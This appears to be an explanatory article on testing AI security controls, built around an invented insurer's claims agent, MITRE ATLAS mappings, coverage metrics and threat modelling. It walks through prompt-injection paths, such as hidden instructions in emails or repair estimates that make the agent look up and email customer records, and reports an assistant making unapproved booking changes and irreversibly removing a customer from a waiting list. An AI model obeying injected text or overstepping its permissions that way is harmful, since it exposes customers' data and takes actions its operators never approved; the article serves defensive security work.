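# Testing whether security controls for AI systems work: technique catalogues, threat modelling and red-team emulation

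## What a security control for an AI system is, and what it means for one to work

A security control is a measure meant to prevent, detect or limit an attack on a computer system, such as a password check or an alarm on unusual log-ins. Organisations that build AI into their business put controls around it too, and eventually a customer, an auditor or a regulator asks whether those controls work. Many organisations answer with a control map, a table that lists attack methods from a published catalogue and names a control against each one. The map is useful, but whether a control works is several questions, and organisations can answer only the easiest of them with a map.

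### The parts of an AI system

An AI system consists of a model and a good deal of ordinary software around it. The model today is usually a large language model (LLM), which produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. An AI agent is a model connected to tools through which it can act, for example by sending email or changing records. Besides the model and tools, an agent has outside data sources, a memory and software for planning its steps, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). It also has identities, meaning the accounts and keys it uses to log in to other systems.

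Six agencies from five countries wrote that guidance: the Australian directorate, the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and the American National Security Agency and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. The agencies regard AI systems as IT systems first, exposed to many of the same attacks as any other, and want organisations to secure them within their existing security programmes.

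Attackers target the weakest part of a system. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue on this basis that the people who test AI models and the people who test networks should work together. They point out that parts that are secure on their own can interact in ways that make the whole system vulnerable. With proper controls, engineers can also build a secure system out of insecure parts. This matters a great deal because nobody yet knows how to make a language model immune to manipulation.

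A scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance shows that an attack on an AI system can start outside the model. A company lets an agent handle purchasing and gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's permissions, alters contracts and approves payments. No alert fires, and the logs look legitimate because every action comes from a trusted account. The attacker gets in through ordinary software and can do this damage because the company has set the agent's permissions too broadly and checked them only once, at launch.

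### The claims assistant

The example from here on is an invented system, an insurer's AI agent called the claims assistant. It reads 10,000 customer emails about claims a day. To answer them, it retrieves documents such as policy terms and repair estimates, looks up customer records, sends email and opens tickets for staff. Each request from the model to another program is a tool call, and the assistant makes 40,000 of them a day, an average of four per email. A person who spent ten seconds on each call would need 111 hours to check one day's work.

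The customer records are the thing worth stealing, and anybody with an email account can write to the system that has access to them.

### Prompt injection

The insurer is most concerned about prompt injection, an attack in which the attacker's text gets a model to follow the attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the instructions to the model. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides them in content that the system will process later, and needs no access to the system.

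Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat and code-completion tools. They distinguished text that sits in a web page or document until the system retrieves it from text that the attacker sends, for example in an email to an assistant that handles mail. The claims assistant is open to both routes, because outsiders write the emails and some of the documents, such as repair estimates.

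Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an attack nearly thirty years old in which someone enters database commands into a field on a web page and the database runs them. The proper fix is to send the command and the field's contents separately, so that the database always treats the contents as data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this fix does not work for prompt injection. The model receives the insurer's instructions and the customer's email as one run of text, and only predicts the next token, a word or a piece of one. Developers can make an attack harder by training the model to prioritise its operator's instructions or by marking the email as data. But the model has no inherent distinction between instructions and data, and David C thinks it very possible that nobody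 will ever fix the vulnerability completely.

He advises treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with less authority can trick into using its authority on their behalf. The worst case is then whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. For the claims assistant, that means reading any customer's record and mailing it to anyone.

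### Preventive, detective and limiting controls

A preventive control tries to stop an attack before it takes effect. A detective control raises an alarm when an attack happens. A limiting control takes for granted that some attacks will get through and restricts what they can achieve. The insurer has one of each:

- C1, a filter for injected instructions in incoming text, is preventive.
- C2, a rule that email goes only to the address on the customer's record unless a person approves, is limiting.
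- C3, an alert on unusual record look-ups, is detective.

The labels are a little imprecise. C2 does not stop an injection, but it may well prevent the theft the injection was meant to achieve, so an auditor could reasonably classify it as preventive. Knowing at which step of an attack a control acts is more important than knowing its label.

Where the rule is enforced also matters. The insurer could write C2 into the model's instructions ("only send email to the address on file") or build it into the program that sends the mail. If the rule is in the instructions, the model reads it in the same run of text as whatever the attacker has written, and may follow the attacker instead. The mail program would apply the rule regardless of the model's output. The Straits Times' *Singapore authorities urge strict limits on AI agent autonomy* reports that Singapore's cyber and digital agencies similarly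 advised consumers in November 2026 to set permissions in the apps themselves, because agents do not always follow chat instructions consistently. David C likewise wants designers to put more weight on safeguards in ordinary code than on keeping malicious text away from the model.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has moved in this direction too. Its ten principles for agent identity, published in October 2026, keep what an agent may do separate from what it decides to try, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. (NIST now writes "super intelligence", or SI, for AI, because a September 2026 executive order requires the term of federal agencies.)

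David C also reports a stricter rule from an online discussion, that a model should have no more privileges than a party has while it is processing that party's text. The claims assistant breaks this rule because it reads mail from strangers while it has access to every customer's record. C2 and C3 partly compensate for this.

The May 2026 guidance from six agencies would call for more caution than this, even for a system that mostly answers letters. It tells organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency, until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. According to the agencies, results from present evaluation methods can shift with small changes of wording, vary between scenarios and only partly reflect real conditions. Agents may also behave differently during evaluation. The agencies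 would therefore confine agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and giving a system access to every policyholder's file seems hard to reconcile with that limit.

An AI system can behave unexpectedly without being attacked. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) summarises one case, from a press report that the Australian agency pointed to in August 2026. An AI assistant dealing with a gym-booking system made unapproved changes so that it could reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also took another customer off a waiting list and could not undo this. A filter like C1 would not have helped, because there was no injected text to find. A rule that restricts actions, as C2 does, applies whatever the cause of the action.

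### Five claims about one control

Suppose the insurer tells its auditor that C1 protects the claims assistant against prompt injection. The insurer could mean any of the following:

1. The control map lists C1 against prompt injection.
2. C1 has a suitable design, so that it would do its job if it ran as specified.
3. C1 sits on the path that the attack takes.
4. C1 has kept operating.
5. C1 holds against an attacker who adapts to it.

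NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* has assessors determine whether controls are implemented correctly, operate as intended and produce the desired outcome. People often confuse these criteria, but a control could easily meet the first two and fail the third.

A map of controls to attacks shows only that somebody has listed a control against an attack. The entry for C1 looks the same whether C1 is a carefully trained classifier or a list of forty forbidden phrases. NIST warns that a related kind of table, which matches its own controls to those in other standards, gives a "general indication" of coverage, and that readers should not assume equivalence from the table alone. Matching controls to attacks calls for at least as much caution, since an attacker stands to gain from any gap between the listed coverage and the actual coverage.

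To show that a control is suitably designed (auditors call this design effectiveness), the insurer needs a written specification and an argument that follows an attack through it step by step. The list of forbidden phrases fails at this stage, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. C2 has a less obvious flaw, which its place on the map doesn't show. If the attacker is also a customer, he can write in with hidden instructions that make the assistant look up someone else's record and send the contents to the address on file, which is his own. The rule as worded permits this. To prevent it, the insurer would have to require that an email's contents and destination belong to the same customer.

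A well-designed control can still fail if it is in the wrong place. If C1 scans only the body of each email, it will miss instructions in a repair estimate that the assistant retrieves later. Greshake and colleagues noticed in 2023 that some systems did not apply their input filters to retrieved content, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend controls at every point where information enters or leaves the system. Evidence that the filter is in the right place includes a diagram of how text actually moves through the system, settings that match the diagram, and a practical test in which the insurer sends a harmless marked message through every entry point and checks whether the filter reacts.

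That test shows where the filter was that day. Afterwards an engineer may switch it off during an outage and forget to switch it back on, or a software update may stop recording the look-ups that C3 depends on. The alert then stays silent, just as it would if nothing were wrong. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance also describes systems that check an agent's permissions only at start-up, which lets an attacker later exploit an approval that should have lapsed. The insurer needs records from the whole period to claim that a control has kept operating, which auditors call operating effectiveness. For C1, a year comes to about 3.65 million emails, and a one-morning demonstration covers very few of them.

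A filter that ran perfectly on all of those emails may still have stopped only the easy attacks. An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the defence, tries again, and keeps what works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences this way, covering both prompt injection and jailbreaks (users' attempts to make a model break its own rules). The developers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Four of the 12 were detectors of the same general kind as C1. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of these and 71% of the time against the fourth.

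These attackers had ample computing power, and in the automated attacks on the detectors they could see the detector's verdict and confidence score after each attempt. A fraudster writing to an insurer may lack these advantages, so the figures do not predict how often C1 would fail in service. They do show that a low success rate for a fixed set of old attacks is very weak evidence that a control would stop a determined opponent. Nasr and colleagues still see some value in detectors, which are easy to deploy and block unsophisticated attacks. An insurer with a public email address probably gets many such attacks.

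The evidence for this last claim has to come from people who know how the control works and seriously try to beat it, and it never amounts to proof. If they fail, the insurer has learned that these people, with this much time and money, did not find a way through. Their methods will also depend on the control. If C2 is a rule in the mail program that doesn't depend on wording, no rewording will get past it. An attacker would do better to manipulate the employee who approves exceptions, or to get the address on the customer's record changed first.

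## Mapping controls to a catalogue of attack techniques

MITRE ATLAS is the best-known catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE, an American non-profit that runs federally funded research centres, launched it in June 2021 and modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on computer networks.

ATLAS has four main kinds of entry. A tactic is something an attacker wants to achieve at one stage of an attack, such as collecting data or getting it out of the system (exfiltration). A technique is a method for achieving that, and a sub-technique is a narrower version. A mitigation is a type of defence, which MITRE links to the techniques it might counter. A case study breaks a real incident or a demonstration down into the techniques involved. One case study covers an attack on a facial recognition system used by a foreign tax authority, with losses of more than $77 million according to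 MITRE (2023).

Prompt injection is technique AML.T0051. The entry describes the general method but doesn't specify how the injected text is worded, where the attacker hides it or what it is meant to make the system do. Those details make up a procedure, which is one concrete way of carrying out the technique. A technique can have an unlimited number of procedures.

Since September 2025 each technique has also had a maturity label. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) define three levels:

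- Feasible: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system.
- Realized: a real attacker has used it in a real incident.

These labels grade the evidence that an attack exists. A technique labelled Feasible may be quite easy to carry out, though perhaps nobody has yet caught a criminal using it. The label also doesn't indicate how well any particular company's defences would hold.

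### ATT&CK, the OWASP lists and NIST AI 100-2

ATT&CK covers ordinary computer systems and is much larger. Its version 20, of 13 October 2026, has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks alone, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Mobile phones and industrial equipment have separate sets. These ordinary attacks threaten the claims assistant too. Without attacking the AI, someone could log in with a stolen employee password and change the address on a customer's record. The assistant would then post that customer's file to the attacker, even if rule C2 worked correctly.

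The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes shorter lists for software developers. Its *Top 10 for LLM Applications* includes prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and leakage of the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model). OWASP also has a top ten for agents. Most entries in these lists are weaknesses in an application, whereas ATLAS techniques are actions an attacker takes. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a survey from Japan's AI Safety Institute, describes the OWASP list for language models as clear and practical but of limited help in understanding what capabilities an attacker needs.

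NIST AI 100-2 is a taxonomy of attacks built on more than 400 references to the research literature. It sorts attacks first by the type of AI system and then by the attacker's objective, so the same attack appears in several places. Model poisoning (tampering with a model so that it misbehaves) has three identifiers, so a company that counted identifiers could claim three successes for one defence against it. Kiribuchi and colleagues also consider two other entries, "Indirect Prompt Injection" and "Misaligned Outputs", to be the same attack listed under different objectives.

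The lists also differ in scope. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) compares their coverage of content safety, rating ATLAS and the OWASP list "No", NIST's taxonomy "Partial" and Cisco's own framework "Yes". Cisco chose the categories, so its rating of its own framework isn't very informative. But the difference still matters to buyers concerned about harmful output, since a supplier could cover all of ATLAS without addressing it.

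### From a technique to a control

ATLAS mitigations are broad, and auditors usually work from a catalogue of controls. The standard one in the United States is NIST's SP 800-53, which federal agencies use for their information systems. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) sets out MITRE's framework for securing AI-enabled systems, which connects ATLAS to SP 800-53. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki's *Navigating the AI Security Landscape*, an organisation following the framework uses ATLAS to identify AI-specific concerns and then to determine which controls are relevant.

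An engineer at the insurer could follow the same route for prompt injection, starting from the technique, AML.T0051. Its mitigations include guardrails, which check what goes into a model and what comes out. In SP 800-53, the closest control for incoming text is SI-10, Information Input Validation ("SI" stands for System and Information Integrity). The insurer's own measure under that heading is C1, its filter for injected instructions.

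Each link in this chain is reasonable, but the fit gets looser along the way. SI-10 checks that an input matches a defined format, for instance that a policy number has the right length and contains only digits. A customer's emailed description of a burst pipe has no such format, so C1 has to judge what the text is meant to do. That is much harder, and an assessor who knows SI-10 from web forms might well test the wrong thing.

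The engineer could just as well have mapped prompt injection to AC-6, Least Privilege, which restricts a program to the access it needs. AC-6 is probably more useful than another filter because it limits what the model can do if an injection succeeds. But if she enters SI-10 first, the cell in the table is filled and she has no obvious reason to look further.

NIST is working on a more specific selection. It plans overlays, which are sets of SP 800-53 controls adapted to one kind of system, for five AI use cases: generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. NIST renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS on 20 October 2026, following the executive order on "super intelligence". NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, as updated that day, lists a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI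 from January 2026 as the drafts so far. It lists no draft of either agent overlay. The claims assistant would come under the single-agent overlay, so for now the insurer has to make its own selection.

An overlay won't be a complete list of controls when it arrives. NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) assumes that the organisation already has the SP 800-53B moderate baseline, a standard set of controls for systems where a breach would do serious harm, though NIST invited other suggestions. A private insurer may never have adopted that baseline, and would then have to do a good deal of ordinary security work before it could use the overlay.

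### A control map for the claims assistant

A small version of the insurer's map might look like this. It covers five techniques from ATLAS and one from ATT&CK, and the last column gives the nearest SP 800-53 control.

| Technique | What it would mean here | Insurer's control | SP 800-53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Prompt Injection (ATLAS) | A customer's email contains hidden instructions | C1, injection filter | SI-10, Information Input Validation |
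| RAG Poisoning (ATLAS) | Someone plants instructions in a document that the assistant later retrieves | C1, injection filter | SI-10, Information Input Validation |
| Data from AI Services: AI Agent Tools (ATLAS) | The assistant looks up other people's records for the attacker | C3, look-up alert | SI-4, System Monitoring |
| Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (ATLAS) | The assistant emails the records out | C2, address rule | AC-4, Information Flow Enforcement |
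| Cost Harvesting (ATLAS) | A flood of long emails runs up the bill for the model | None | None |
| Valid Accounts (ATT&CK) | A thief uses an employee's password to change the address on file | None | None |

RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a model documents that the system fetches at the moment it needs them.

The two empty rows are the most useful part of the table. Perhaps nobody at the insurer had thought of a flood of emails as an attack, and a daily spending limit is an easy fix. The last row could have come from either catalogue, because ATLAS has its own Valid Accounts entry, adapted from ATT&CK.

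The filled rows need more care. C1 appears twice, so a single failure of the filter would leave two techniques without a control. If C1 reads only email bodies, the second row is already wrong. C2 still has its loophole for attackers who are themselves customers. The insurer could add all this to the table, but it would have to investigate each control first, and most of the value would come from that investigation.

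### Coverage percentages

Four of the six rows have a control, so the insurer could report 67% coverage. It could raise that figure without changing anything about the claims assistant. Dropping the Valid Accounts row, on the ground that stealing a password involves no AI, would raise coverage to 80%. Also dropping Cost Harvesting, on the ground that it is a matter for the finance department, would raise it to 100%.

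The same thing happens on a larger scale as ATLAS grows. At its launch ATLAS had 30 techniques and 17 sub-techniques, according to MITRE (2021). By September 2025 MITRE counted 66 and 46, a total of 112. For 2026 the totals come from secondary sources. LatticeFlow AI's *MITRE / ATLAS* gives 84 techniques and 56 sub-techniques for version 5.4.0, or 140 together. EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, from a company that trains security staff, gives 178 in a later edition. Suppose that an organisation has controls listed against 70 entries and does no further work:

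| ATLAS edition | Techniques and sub-techniques | Coverage with 70 entries |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 (MITRE) | 112 | 63% |
| Version 5.4.0, early 2026 (LatticeFlow AI) | 140 | 50% |
| Later in 2026 (EC-Council) | 178 | 39% |

The 2026 figures are somewhat uncertain. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* attributes the 84 techniques to version 5.1.0, released in November 2025, and reports that version 5.4.0 added more in February. EC-Council gives a total of 178 "techniques", but that count probably includes sub-techniques, because MITRE's May 2026 data file (MITRE, 2026) has only 101 techniques. An organisation that mixed the two units by dividing its 70 entries by those 101 techniques would report 69%.

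Some of this growth comes from new attacks and some from dividing attacks more finely. In the September 2025 release, MITRE added AI Agent Context Poisoning, which means corrupting the information an agent works from, and two sub-techniques, one for an agent's memory and one for a single conversation. Because these three entries cover one idea, an organisation with a good defence against all of it gains three covered entries, while one with no defence has three new gaps instead of one.

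Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that a project with companies such as Microsoft and JPMorganChase helped develop more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, and that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases. A coverage percentage given without a version number could therefore be out of date within weeks.

Reorganisations have a similar effect. In April 2026, MITRE split ATT&CK's "Defense Evasion" tactic into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment" (*Updates*, April 2026). SCYTHE, which sells attack-simulation software, points out that every detection rule, report and coverage map with the old label now needs revising.

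A percentage also gives every technique equal weight. On the insurer's map, a spending limit and a defence against the theft of customer records would each add one row. It would help a lot if organisations published the count itself, the ATLAS version, and which entries they left out and why. Leaving entries out can be legitimate, since an insurer that trains no models has no training data to poison. But the organisation that wants a high score usually decides which entries are irrelevant, so someone else should check the list.

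### What catalogues are good for

A catalogue is still useful. Without one, most organisations would rely on a list of the attacks their staff happen to have heard of. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), an assessment from a software consultancy, recommends ATLAS partly because the firm's consultants have found that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or treat them as a formality. With an identifier for each attack, the people who run the model, the people who watch the network and an outside auditor can at least tell that they are discussing the same one.

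ATLAS's case studies and Realized labels are also useful evidence when managers dismiss an attack on an AI system as something that only happens in laboratories. An organisation short of time could reasonably begin with the Realized techniques that apply to its system. It would be unwise to stop there, because attackers can learn other techniques from published research.

A catalogue is also a decent minimum list of techniques to ask suppliers about. Prompt injection has its own identifier and plenty of published research, so it is informative if a supplier has no answer for it, however well the supplier would handle more obscure attacks. If two suppliers map their controls to the same ATLAS version, the buyer can compare them row by row, although this compares only what the suppliers claim. The entries are also a convenient starting point for practical work. Cunningham and Dotter mention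 playbooks for imitating attacks on AI systems, including prompt injection against company chatbots.

### Attacks that are missing from the catalogue

A minimum list may still omit things that matter. In June 2025 Kiribuchi and colleagues compared their own survey of attacks with ATLAS and found five that ATLAS lacked:

- attribute inference, working out an unknown fact about a person whose data went into training the model;
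- property inference, working out facts about the training data as a whole;
- prompt stealing, reconstructing someone's prompt from the model's output;
- adversarial fine-tuning, giving a model further training that makes it misbehave, for example by removing its safeguards;
- Rowhammer, a hardware attack that corrupts data by accessing neighbouring parts of a computer's memory over and over.

MITRE has published many releases since then and may have added some of these attacks. The insurer also has more important attacks to worry about. If it rents its model from a developer, the developer is better placed to deal with fine-tuning and faulty memory chips.

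Using several catalogues helps but can still leave gaps. The same survey found two attacks missing from NIST's taxonomy, code injection and adversarial fine-tuning. ATLAS has entries for code injection, so an organisation using both catalogues would have found that attack but still missed adversarial fine-tuning.

Gaps in ATLAS matter more when people use it to measure completeness. Suppose the designers of a new security framework for agents "validate" it by mapping each part to ATLAS. A perfect result means only that they found something in the framework to list against every ATLAS entry. The mapping doesn't cover attacks missing from ATLAS, and it doesn't involve attacking a system that uses the framework. It is a sensible check for omissions, but calling it validation encourages readers to think the defences have stopped attacks.

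### Turning ATLAS into rules

Requiring evidence for every cell can improve a control map. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) propose doing this with fixed rules, so that two assessors who agree on the evidence must reach the same result.

Their assessor scores 62 controls from 0 to 3 by inspecting a specified piece of evidence for each, such as a configuration file or a scan report, against a written scale. Each ATLAS mitigation then gets its own score from the controls behind it. Some of these controls are mandatory, and others are "compensating", meaning that any one of them will do. The formula is:

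mitigation score = min(lowest mandatory score, highest compensating score)

If a mitigation has no controls of one kind, that part of the formula counts as 3.

For each technique, Huang and colleagues divide the mitigations into core ones, which block the attack directly, and optional ones, which add further protection. The scores determine how feasible the technique is, from 3 (most feasible) down to 0. The assessor works down the following list and stops at the first line that fits:

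- Feasibility 3: some core mitigation scores 0.
- Feasibility 2: some core mitigation scores 1, or some optional one scores 0.
- Feasibility 1: some core mitigation scores 2, or some optional one scores 1.
- Feasibility 0: every core mitigation scores 3 and every optional one at least 2.

Suppose the insurer applies this to the theft of records by email, and the only core mitigation is restricting where the assistant can send data. The mandatory controls are the address rule in the mail program, which scores 3, and a log of who approved each exception, which scores 1 because staff often leave it blank. The compensating controls are the look-up alert, which scores 2, and a daily sending limit, which scores 0 because nobody has built it. The mitigation scores min(1, 2) = 1, and feasibility is 2. If staff start keeping the log properly and its score rises to 3, the mitigation scores min(3, 2)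 = 2, and feasibility falls to 1, provided that no optional mitigation scores 0.

This is clearly better than a cell that contains only "C2", because the insurer can see that the log is the weak point and an auditor can trace the result back to a file. However, the name "compensating" is a bit misleading. In this formula, a strong compensating control can never make up for a weak mandatory one and can only avoid lowering the score.

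In the first of two tests of the framework, Huang and colleagues used a solver, a program that searches systematically for counterexamples. They checked that the rules always give an answer, that the answer stays on the scale, that the rules apply in the right order, and that a stronger control never makes an attack look more feasible. The solver found no counterexamples in 302 checks.

They then applied the rules to five open-source AI projects. In the main experiment they raised a chosen group of controls to the top score and ran the rules again. A summary index of risk fell from 198 to 184 for KServe, software for running models, and from 324 to 266 for Cassava Example. The number of techniques with feasibility 0 rose from 2 to 9 for KServe and from 0 to 9 for vLLM, another program for running models. The worst-rated techniques did not improve, because they depended on core controls outside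 the chosen group. Huang and colleagues also made real changes in copies of the projects, such as adding automatic security scans, to test whether the scores would change.

So the rules are consistent, and the scores change when the evidence changes. But "feasibility" here is calculated from an assessor's ratings, and these experiments don't show whether a technique rated 0 would fail if somebody tried it. An assessor could properly give C2 a 3 because it is enforced in code, and a customer could still use the loophole in its wording. The framework explicitly leaves out attackers who change their strategy. Its results also depend on human decisions about which controls support which mitigation. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this, and keep those decisions in a versioned file so that others can dispute them.

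### What technique counts missed in 832 cases

A study by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, applied a catalogue of attack techniques to a large number of real attackers and compared the number of techniques each attacker used with how dangerous that attacker was. These attackers used AI to attack other systems, so the study's figures do not show how often people will try to manipulate an AI system like the claims assistant.

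In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, summarised each account's activity, extracted the techniques from the summaries and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK, which produced 13,873 observations. The most common activity was writing malware, found in 560 of the accounts.

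Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled attackers it studied used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The gap is small, although security teams have traditionally taken a wide range of techniques as a sign of a capable attacker. Anthropic attributes this to AI, which can now carry out difficult steps for people who could not have managed them alone.

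Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's profile, how much the model had contributed and the actual or potential harm. The correlation between this score and the number of techniques was 0.27, so the number of techniques explains about 7% of the variation in risk scores. The kind of technique was more informative. The 54 attackers who used AI for lateral movement (getting from one machine to others inside a network) had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall.

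These numbers may be unreliable because Anthropic designed the risk score itself, and the sample contains only people it caught and could describe in detail. An account might also show more techniques just because its summary is longer. Still, the least and most skilled differ by only four techniques, so I would be surprised if better data made the count a good measure of danger.

The most dangerous attacker in the sample best shows why counting techniques is a poor way to measure risk. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a state-sponsored espionage campaign in which the attackers had set up Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to run most of the operation by itself. The agent executed commands, exploited weaknesses, stole credentials and decided what to do next, and people stepped in only at a few key moments. This group received the maximum risk score of 100, but it used only 30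 techniques. Dozens of medium-risk attackers each used about as many, and several low-risk attackers used more.

Although all 13,873 observations could be mapped to ATT&CK, it had no identifier for an AI agent that links the stages of an attack and makes decisions along the way. Guru and colleagues consider the use of such an agent the main thing that set the group apart. MITRE may have narrowed this gap since. Anthropic was discussing it with MITRE in June, and version 20 of ATT&CK, released in October, includes new techniques focused on AI.

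The insurer's map has a similar weakness. Prompt injection, the look-up of records and the email that sends them out are in separate rows, each with its own control. But they can be consecutive steps in one attack, which the assistant could complete in seconds, before anyone has read the alert from C3. Whether the controls would stop that attack depends on the order of the steps and the connections between them, which the map doesn't show.

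## Modelling the threats to one particular system

To know whether the insurer's controls would stop a whole attack, someone has to work out how an attacker could get from an email to the customer records in this system. The usual way to do this is threat modelling. A threat model describes one system's assets, its attackers, the points where they can get in and the paths they could take from there.

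Microsoft has had written methods for this since 1999, according to Shostack (2008), in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*. He also reduced the work to four questions, which Yskout, Heyman and colleagues (2020), in *Threat modeling*, use as their outline: what the team is building, what can go wrong with it, what to do about that, and whether the team has done the job well enough. For the claims assistant, the work comes to seven steps:

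1. State the assets and the harms that matter.
2. Draw the data flows.
3. Mark the trust boundaries.
4. List the attackers, with their access and resources.
5. Derive attack paths.
6. Rank the paths.
7. Turn each path into a claim that a test could refute.

Teams that attack AI systems often seem to start without a threat model, judging by the published papers Sinha and colleagues reviewed. These teams may then spend their time on whatever attack they know best.

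### Assets, data flows and trust boundaries

The customer records are the obvious asset, and the obvious harm is that they are disclosed. Altered records can also do damage, the insurer could lose money, and customers could go without replies. It helps to estimate the size of each harm, because losing one record and losing a hundred thousand call for different controls.

A data-flow diagram has four kinds of element: external entities (people or systems outside the software), processes (running programs), data stores, and the data flows between them. For the claims assistant, the external entities are customers, repair shops and the insurer's staff. The processes are the assistant, the mail program and the payments program. The stores are the customer database, the document store and the ticket queue. About a dozen flows connect these elements.

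The payments program is on the diagram because some tickets never reach staff. The insurer pays any claim below $400 without review if a repair estimate is attached, and the payments program takes those tickets straight from the queue. So the assistant can cause a payment just by opening a ticket, although it has no payment tool. The security team could easily have missed this, since the claims department made the rule.

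The next step is to mark the trust boundaries, the points where data or requests pass between parts of the system that the insurer trusts to different degrees.

| Boundary | What crosses it | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Customers to assistant | Emails | Anybody can write one |
| Repair shops to document store | Repair estimates | Once in the store, an outsider's text looks like the insurer's own |
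| Model to tools | Look-ups, record changes, emails, tickets | A request may really come from whoever wrote the text the model has just read |
| Ticket queue to payments program | Small claims | The program pays on the strength of what the ticket contains |

The boundary between the model and its tools is easy to miss because the insurer controls both sides. But once the model has read a stranger's email, the insurer should check the model's requests to those tools as carefully as if the stranger had made them.

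The list of attackers needs more detail than "hackers". The insurer's might start with these four:

- A stranger can send any number of emails.
- A policyholder can also receive replies, because there is an address on his record.
- A repair shop can write documents that the assistant will read later.
- An employee can approve exceptions to C2, the rule about where email may go.

A stranger can become a policyholder for the price of the cheapest policy, so the insurer shouldn't trust policyholders much more than strangers. It should also note what each attacker can't do. None of these four attackers can see the score that C1, the injection filter, gives an email, so adapting an attack to the filter takes longer.

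### STRIDE

STRIDE is Microsoft's checklist of six threat categories. The definitions below follow *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015).

| Category | Meaning | Example for the claims assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone impersonates a legitimate user or program | A thief forges a policyholder's email address |
| Tampering | Someone changes data without authority | An attacker gets the address on a customer's record changed |
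| Repudiation | Someone can deny having done something | An employee denies approving an exception, and the whole team shares one log-in |
| Information disclosure | Someone obtains private information | One customer receives another's record |
| Denial of service | Someone makes the system unavailable to its users | A flood of long emails uses up the day's budget for the model |
| Elevation of privilege | Someone gains access that the system normally protects | A stranger's email gets the assistant to use its access to the records on his behalf |

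The analyst considers the relevant categories for each element in the diagram. External entities are open to spoofing and repudiation. Data stores and data flows are open to tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. Processes are open to all six categories. The insurer's diagram has three external entities, three stores, twelve flows and three processes, which gives 6 + 9 + 36 + 18 = 69 combinations to consider. For each one, STRIDE supplies a tree of typical threats, and the analyst discards those that the team's written assumptions rule out. If the team has wrongly assumed that the mail server rejects forged addresses, the analyst will discard a real spoofing threat, so somebody should also check the assumptions.

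This is tedious, but it reveals problems that a list of attacks doesn't. One is repudiation: the database log records every look-up under the assistant's own account, so after a theft the insurer couldn't tell which of the day's 10,000 emails had caused it. Recording the email's number with each tool call would fix that.

STRIDE is older than language models, and prompt injection fits it awkwardly. The table lists prompt injection under elevation of privilege, but an analyst who had never heard of the attack probably wouldn't think of it from that category's name. Some researchers have therefore adapted the categories. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) extends tampering to the contamination of training data and treats jailbreaking as the AI form of elevation of privilege. *ASTRIDE* (2025) adds a seventh category for attacks specific to AI agents. It makes little difference which category an attack belongs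 to, as long as something prompts the analyst to look for it.

### Attack trees

With STRIDE the analyst considers one element at a time. An attack tree starts from an attacker's goal and branches into the ways of reaching it. Some branches are alternatives, and others are steps that the attacker has to complete together. Here is a small tree for stealing another customer's record, with invented estimates of the attacker's effort:

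- Have the assistant email the record to the attacker (3 days in total)
  - write an email that gets past C1 and makes the assistant look up the victim: 3 days
  - have the reply sent to the attacker's own address on file: no effort
- Have the assistant change the victim's address, then ask for the file (4 days)
  - get a repair estimate into the document store: 1 day
  - hide instructions in it that get past C1 and make the assistant change the address: 3 days
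  - write in from the new address: no effort
- Change the address with a stolen staff password, then ask for the file (10 days)

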